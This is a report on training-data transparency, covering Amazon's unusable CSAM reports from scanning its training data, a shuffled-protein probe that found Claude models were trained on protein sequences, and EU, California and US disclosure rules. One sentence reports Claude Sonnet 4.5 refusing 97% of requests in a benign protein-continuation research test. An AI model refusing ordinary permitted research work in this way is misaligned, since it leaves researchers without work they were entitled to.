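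Most investigators have much less to work with. Worth and colleagues took 135 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and identified 54 AI systems behind them. For 29 of these, including driverless cars, facial recognition and recommendation systems, they could not establish which model was involved. The other 25 scored an average of 2 out of 10 for transparency about data, and nine scored zero. For about 40%, something had been disclosed about filtering harmful data, though a partial description was enough to earn the point. The team chose incidents whose reports mentioned data and did not contact the companies, so the figures are a rough guide to what an outsider can find alone.

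### Assigning responsibility: Amazon's million reports

Amazon found the suspected material itself, removed it before training and reported it, but left out most of the information others needed to act on it.

US technology companies must report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline, a service run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Amazon set up a separate account for reporting material it found while scanning AI training data. That account sent 30,759 reports in 2024, or about 84 a day, and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. By the end of 2025 it had sent about 1.1 million.

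NCMEC couldn't use Amazon's reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said in a Bloomberg investigation, also published as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, that the reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online, and that NCMEC had told Amazon they were "inactionable". NCMEC could not get the pictures taken down, and the police could not look for the children in them.

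Meanwhile, the public got a misleading account of the reports. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon. The newspaper published a correction the next day, which Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes as minor. The correction said that the count also included attempts to create such images, but it did not mention training data. A press release for a US Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

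Amazon's reports were matches between files in the training data and a database of known abuse images of real victims. Bloomberg's reporters found in January 2026 that none of the reports concerned AI-generated images. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI-generated abuse material at Stanford, responded to Bloomberg's article the same day in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She had wondered about Amazon's numbers for six months, and at first thought every report concerned real abuse imagery.

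That turned out to be wrong too. Amazon told Bloomberg that it scanned with a deliberately loose threshold, which produced many false matches. It wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had opened an inquiry, that human review had found 99.60% of the 1,098,047 detections to be false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 images and videos as CSAM and withdrew the other reports.

NCMEC gave the Senate a breakdown of the 1.5 million AI-related reports it received in 2025, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published in *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

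| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' finds in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and adding a text prompt to try to create it | Over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
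| Other uses, including chats | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but the report didn't show how | Over 133,000 |

The 7,000 reports in the third row come closest to what the headlines described, although some of the attempts and alterations may also have produced new images.

Amazon chose the loose threshold and sent the matches to NCMEC before anyone had checked them. A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning a corpus, but it is a poor basis for reports to the police, because known abuse images are so rare that false matches far outnumber real ones. Amazon could have discovered this early by reviewing a random 1,000 of the flagged files, of which about four would have been real matches.

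Amazon was also responsible for the missing sources. The reports included neither the file nor its hash value, according to an NCMEC email that Pfefferkorn summarized. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable because the data came from third parties. But NCMEC told the Senate that an Amazon representative had described the systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content. When Amazon reviewed the reports, it supplied web addresses for confirmed images where they were available. At least some of the provenance evidently existed or could be recovered, so its absence from the reports was partly a design choice.

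Part of the problem was due to the reporting form. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". According to Pfefferkorn, companies tick it for several different things, including an AI-generated image, a user's text prompt, and a known image that turned up in training data. NCMEC had known about this ambiguity for about a year. Its technical documentation says the box means that the file is believed to contain AI-generated content, which was not true of Amazon's files, so Amazon also used the form incorrectly. The form also has no dedicated field for the details of a hash match, although companies can explain the match in a text box.

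The form doesn't explain why the sources are missing, because other companies used the same one. McNulty told Bloomberg that the other companies' AI-related reports were very few and included enough detail to pass on to the police. The law also didn't require Amazon to add more. In a letter to NCMEC, Grassley quoted its statement that there are no legal requirements on what information a report must include.

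NCMEC shares responsibility for the public misunderstanding. Its blog post about an "alarming increase" in AI-related reports did not explain that the category covered several different things. Pfefferkorn also asks whether NCMEC pressed Amazon for an explanation when the number of reports jumped. Amazon's warning in 2024 suggests that NCMEC knew the reports would lack sources, but NCMEC says it learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

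The inquiry led to changes. In August 2026 NCMEC reported that Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), the reports now include source addresses, file names and the files themselves. Amazon says it has substantially reduced its false positive rate but gives no new figure. It has not published an estimate of how many abuse images its scans missed, so outsiders know the filter's precision in 2025 but not its recall.

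Testing Amazon's models would not have helped with any of this. Amazon says it isn't aware of its models ever generating CSAM, which may well be true, but the children in the 4,376 confirmed files were harmed by the people who made and shared the images, whether or not a model learned from them. Finding the websites required their addresses, which only the developer that collected the data could provide.

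Amazon also confirmed more than four times as many abuse images in its private data as experts had confirmed in LAION-5B. The searches covered different amounts of data and used different methods, so the counts can't show whose data was worse. Private collections can contain such material too, and outsiders learned about Amazon's only because the company reported it.

### Working out the training data from outputs

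When a developer publishes no record, outsiders can sometimes infer some of what it would have contained from the model's answers. Xinming Tu of the company Phylo did this for proteins in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (2026), to find out whether language models had learned from databases of protein sequences or only from what people write about proteins. Testing models on famous proteins can't settle this, because many papers print those proteins' sequences.

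Tu therefore used 668 little-studied proteins from bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. The proteins came from 167 families whose function is unknown, each with at most three papers about it. Tu cut each protein at five points, gave the model everything before the cut, and asked it to continue, scoring only the first amino acid of each answer. Tu then repeated the test with each protein's amino acids in random order.

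The method depends on the shuffled copies. A model can do better than random guessing just by naming common amino acids, but this works equally well on real and shuffled proteins. Only a model that has learned how real proteins are put together should do better on the real ones. Claude Fable 5.2 named the next amino acid correctly 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on real proteins minus accuracy on shuffled ones |
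|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General language model | 45.1 points |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein model | 32.5 points |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein model | 27.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General language model | 27.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General language model | 8.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General language model | 0.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best of 14 models from other companies | General language model | 2.9 points |

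Tu also looked for signs that the skill came from sequence data. Larger protein families give a model more examples to learn from, and the latest Claude models did better on them, as the protein models did. This was true even of families that no paper discusses. In a test with Leo Tianlai Chen, the models also predicted 56 proteins that became public only in August 2026, after their training data ended, so they had not simply memorized the answers. Toolome's directory entry for the test, *LLM-bioseq-probe*, notes that the test sets, the code and all the models' replies are public, so others can check the analysis.

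This is strong evidence that Anthropic trained the recent models on a large number of protein sequences. Training on written articles would not explain the pattern, and better general reasoning would not explain why other leading models scored near zero. A reader could not work this out from Anthropic's brief published descriptions of its data.

But the test doesn't reveal most of what a curation record covers. Outsiders can't tell from it which database the sequences came from, whether another model generated some of them, when in training Anthropic used them, or what Anthropic left out. All 668 proteins come from bacteria and archaea, but the biosecurity concern is mostly about viruses.

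Someone could run the same test on viral proteins, but a low score would be hard to interpret. Anthropic might have filtered out viral sequences, or the model might be worse at them even without filtering, as Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models that had seen every virus in the database. The model might also refuse to answer. When Tu tried another version of the test, in which the model continues a partly written reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97% of the requests. Anthropic could resolve the question by disclosing whether it filtered out viral proteins.

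A model that shows no sign of sequence training may still be good at working with proteins. The GPT models scored close to zero in Tu's test, yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that they can design new proteins through reasoning and code, without specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets, although specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. A company that relied on Tu's result to conclude that GPT models can't help with protein design would be seriously mistaken.

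Tu's method also depends on a clean control, which most training data lacks. Shuffling a protein keeps its amino acids but destroys its biological meaning. There is no similar control for a set of facts about weapons, because a model might have learned the same facts from a textbook, a news article or another model's answers.

A dispute over Claude's biology research shows the difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had found promising enzymes by searching databases of gene sequences. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the same enzymes for four years but had not published his findings. His team had shared key results with Claude while using it for coding and writing, and he suspected that Anthropic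 had trained later models on those results.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Claude could also have reached the result independently, since it was searching large databases. Asking the model more questions is unlikely to show which happened, because it could give the same correct answer whether it worked the result out or was trained on the team's notes. An auditor with access to the list of training sources could check Anthropic's statement directly.

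### Who would read the records

Another objection is that hardly anyone would read the records. Most chatbot users will never open a technical report, and a list of filters and thresholds would mean little to them.

A few specialist readers can protect everyone else, though. A few researchers found the abuse images in LAION-5B, and their work led to a cleaner index for later users. Two reporters corrected a mistake about Amazon's data that had misled journalists, legislators and researchers for half a year. Companies building products also need only a few lines of a record, such as the languages a filter covers. Ordinary users may also benefit directly from this information. Worth and colleagues cite a study in which explanations of the training data helped users understand and evaluate machine learning systems.

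The Amazon case partly supports the skeptics. The reporters got their answer by asking the company, not by reading a document, and the full figures came out only through a Senate inquiry. Many readers misunderstood the published figure of 485,000 reports because NCMEC had not explained what the category covered. A number published without a definition or an error rate can leave readers worse informed than no number.

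Amazon could have sent NCMEC a two-sentence explanation when the scans began. Pfefferkorn drafted one, which said that the reports came from scanning AI training data for known abuse images, that the loose threshold had probably produced many false positives, and that to Amazon's knowledge none of the material was AI-generated.

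## What the law requires developers to disclose

No law required Amazon to send NCMEC that explanation. Developers now have some legal duties to describe their training data, under the European Union's AI Act since August 2025 and a California statute since January 2026. Neither law requires a full curation record, and most of what developers must publish concerns where their data came from rather than what they removed.

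### Two private documents under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. A developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, has to prepare a technical file for officials, information for the companies that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content.

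Annex XI of the Act sets out what the technical file must contain. The developer has to describe the type and origin of the data, how it obtained and selected the data, the number of data points, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. It also has to describe its "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". The wording is from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law marked up with the July 2026 amendments.

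The annex doesn't require a developer to explain which harms a filter targeted, how much the filter removed or how often it was wrong, though the developer could put most of a curation record into this file. The expected detail depends on the model's size and risk. The developer hands over the file only if a national authority or the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, asks for it. Journalists and independent researchers have no right to see it.

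Downstream developers get a shorter document. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires it to cover practical matters such as input formats, software versions and the license, as well as "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". The annex leaves out the examples of cleaning and filtering and does not specify how detailed the description must be.

The company in the specimen record, which wanted to build a chemistry tutor in English and Spanish, would therefore be entitled to some account of how the developer curated its data. The developer might satisfy the law by replying "we used keyword lists and classifiers", without mentioning that the filter may have missed more in Spanish. If the developer sent nothing, the company could complain to the AI Office, which opened a channel for such complaints in August 2026.

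Developers that release models under free and open-source licenses don't have to prepare either document unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. This exception weakens the rules for the models where filtering matters most. For many of them, the public summary is the only one of the three documents the law requires.

### The public summary

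The European Commission published the form for this summary in July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that open-source developers must complete it too. The summary covers every stage of training, from the first web crawl to fine-tuning.

Its longest part covers data sources. Developers have to name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type they used. They also have to name their web crawlers and list the sites that supplied the most content. For most companies, that means the top 10% of sites by volume, and for small ones, the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer.

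An investigator could use this information. A completed template for each model would usually have told the Stanford researchers which ones had used LAION-5B.

The template requires much less detail about filtering. Section 3.2 calls for a "general description" of measures, such as blocklists, keywords and classifiers, to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. It mentions CSAM, terrorist content and the unauthorized use of copyrighted works. Developers don't have to give specific details of their internal practices.

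This section does not cover harmful material that is legal to hold. Some weapons instructions could count as terrorist content, but a published virology paper would not, so a developer that ran the *Deep Ignorance* filter on its corpus would not have to mention it here. The developer of an image model would also not have to disclose here whether it had removed legal pornography.

Readers also can't estimate how much a developer removed, because the template requires the size of the corpus after processing but not before, and only as one of three wide bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

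The Commission deliberately left these details out to protect commercially sensitive information, which the notice says includes "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The template requires specifics only where people, mostly copyright owners and those whose personal data a company collected, need them to exercise their rights under EU law.

That reasoning is weak when applied to a safety filter's error rates. According to the notice, the summary is also meant to help downstream developers judge how diverse the data is and take steps against discrimination. To do so, they would need to know about the uneven effects of filtering, such as the loss of text about women, but no field in the template would reveal these.

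### The Code of Practice

The Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. A company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The transparency chapter includes a standard form for the two private documents. The form is more specific than the Act because it has an entry for methods of detecting unsuitable data, including CSAM and nonconsensual intimate images. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It lists filtering training data among the measures a developer might use to reduce such risks, and the developer has to describe its chosen measures in a report to the AI Office.

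A filter for weapons knowledge is more likely to appear in this report than in any other official document. But developers can choose other measures, and the full report goes to officials, not to the public or to companies that use the model.

Signing is optional, and companies can sign part of the code. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026; GPAI means general-purpose AI). Meta refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way, so the main effect of a refusal is that outsiders lose a standard form that would make developers' answers easier to compare.

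### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply to new models on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can also test a model, with access to the source code if necessary, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

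The AI Office's power to demand information matters most for filtering. The Office could ask for the figures that a curation record should contain, such as the share of data removed and the error rates, as long as it needs them to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act. The Act doesn't require developers to filter out dangerous but legal material, so officials would have little reason to ask about most models. They have more reason to ask about the most advanced models, whose developers must reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists CBRN incidents among those risks.

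In July 2026, the EU postponed part of the Act, giving developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply. The delay does not affect the AI Office's new powers over general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a separate grace period until August 2027. If a developer can't recover some information about an older model, it may leave gaps in the summary as long as it explains them. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, a critique by Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to extend this period.

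The AI Office used its powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks, and requested the summary and an account of how they follow copyright rules. The other concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. By this description, neither set dealt specifically with safety filtering.

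These requests come before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer representing some of the developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they had until then dealt with a cooperative regulator. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the Act allows fines for model developers that fail to comply or give misleading answers.

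### What developers have published in Europe

Large developers were slow to publish summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models in 2025 with only brief descriptions of their training data, far less than the template requires. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from six leading companies and found none. They found four from smaller developers, plus a document from Microsoft that resembled one.

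The number of public summaries grew quickly as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, the research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 in early August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By December the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), had found 80 and listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase.

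The summaries vary in quality. The group grades each one on transparency (how clear and complete it is) and usefulness (whether people can act on it).

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
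| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

A summary can get a good grade without containing a curation record. Only 17 of the 242 checks in the group's published paper concern data processing, which in the template means copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Apertus received full marks for that part, but the template has no question about languages that a filter doesn't cover, which include most of Apertus's languages.

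Developers often don't make clear what they did, even about illegal content. Microsoft says in its summaries that it "may use" certain measures to filter such material, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists measures that its process "may include". Readers can't tell whether either company applied any of them to the model in question. In August the group reported that xAI did not mention removing CSAM, or any other relevant measure, in the section on illegal content in its summary for Grok. That doesn't prove xAI kept such material, but a company choosing an image generator would have good reason to ask whether it did.

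The information on sources had gaps too. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated snapshots they had used. With that detail, investigators could download the same pages and check them for harmful material, at least as they were before the developer filtered them. None of the August summaries listed the websites the developer had crawled, although the template requires it.

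Some open-weight models have no summary. The tracker lists gpt-oss, the OpenAI models whose model card mentions a filter for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, as missing one. OpenAI says it is publishing training data summaries in compliance with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is not among the tracker's 80 summaries or its 46 missing ones, so its European users depend on what Moonshot chose to announce about removing hacking material.

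Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to handle the paperwork, since much smaller teams have done so. This is persuasive on staff and money, but smaller developers sometimes have less to explain. Bria, an image company with good grades, trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. Apertus had built its model to be open from the start. A company with a huge private corpus and pending copyright suits faces more work and more legal risk, which may explain the vague wording, though not the missing summaries.

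### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. It applies to systems released in 2022 or later that are available to people in the state. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the idea behind such laws to nutrition labels, which give shoppers a short, standard account of what is in their food.

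The required disclosures include whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. As written, this covers more than the European template because it isn't limited to illegal content. A developer that removed virology papers to make its model safer has modified its data for a purpose and must disclose that publicly.

In practice, the law requires very little detail. A developer can write that it filtered its data "to improve quality and safety" without naming the harms, the method or the amount removed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries in general terms. The chemistry tutoring company would learn that the developer had filtered the data, but not whether the filter had removed any chemistry material.

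The law also has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices, which lets courts impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation.

xAI sued in December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that information about its datasets is a trade secret, so that forced publication amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment, and that "high-level summary" is too vague for a company to know what it has to publish. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

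The trade secret argument has some merit for data sources, since a list of unusual datasets could help a competitor. It is much weaker for filtering, where a company can comply with one general sentence. The complaint that the requirements are vague is fair, but so far the vagueness has mostly helped developers, who can choose the least informative reading. A law that required developers to disclose the share of data they removed and the measured error rates of their filters would be clearer for companies and far more useful to everyone else.

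### Federal moves and the White House Accord

The federal government has tried to limit state laws of this kind. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That First Amendment concern is close to xAI's argument. Supporters of the order say companies can't reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules.

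The executive order instructed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law such as California's AB 2013, and this one created no national duty to describe training data. A national standard could help outsiders if it covered filtering, but it could also give them less information than California requires now.

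In September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Auditors could check a sample of what a filter removed, if companies let them see it. The White House announced deadlines for safety teams, auditors and internal controls, but no separate commitment on training data. An audit of controls might confirm only that a company has a filtering procedure and that its staff follow it. The standards and each company's contract with its auditor will determine whether auditors look at the data itself and whether the results are published.

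### Voluntary commitments on child safety

The most specific promises about filtering come from a voluntary program on child safety. In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, announced principles called Safety by Design. Ten companies signed up at the start, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

They agreed to avoid data sources with a known risk of containing CSAM, to remove any CSAM they found and to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities. They also agreed to address the risk of training image, video and audio models on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content. Neither the European template nor the California law specifically mentions this mixture of legal material.

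The program does less to inform outsiders. The child-safety documents that Thorn recommends are mainly for the developer's own staff, meant to "guide your team's decisions". The companies also promised to share their progress, and the first reports that Thorn published came from two smaller signatories, Civitai, a site where people share image models, and Metaphysic, a visual effects company. Such reports rely on the companies' own accounts.

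Amazon signed the principles and reported what it found, but in a form that NCMEC couldn't use. A commitment to report is of little use to investigators unless it also covers what the report should contain.

Thorn argues that companies have a commercial reason to take part, since legal liability and damage to their reputations would cost more than prevention. This gives them a reason to remove abuse images, but not necessarily to publish what they found. A legal duty to publish would subject every developer to the kind of scrutiny LAION faced.

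### The rules compared

| Instrument | Who must disclose | To whom | Does it cover safety filtering? | Penalty | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical file | Developers of general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Filtering methods in general, with no required figures | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026, with older models exempt until August 2027 |
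| AI Act, downstream information | The same developers | Companies that build on the model | "Curation methodologies", with no set level of detail | The same | The same |
| AI Act, public summary | All developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones | Anyone | Only measures against illegal content, in general terms | The same | 80 summaries found and 46 apparently missing |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Mainly the AI Office | Yes, as one possible measure against systemic risk, and through an entry on unsuitable data | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply | In use, with some companies signing only part or none of it |
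| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available in the state | Anyone | Whether and why the developer cleaned or modified its data | None of its own, so enforcement relies on general business law | In effect since January 2026, despite a lawsuit by xAI |
| White House Accord | Six companies that agreed to audits | Outside auditors | Not specified | None | Auditors due by December 31, 2026, and standards for controls a month later |
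| Safety by Design | Companies that sign it | The authorities, for confirmed CSAM, and the public, through progress reports | CSAM, and the mixing of children's images with adult content | None | Voluntary, based on companies' own reports |
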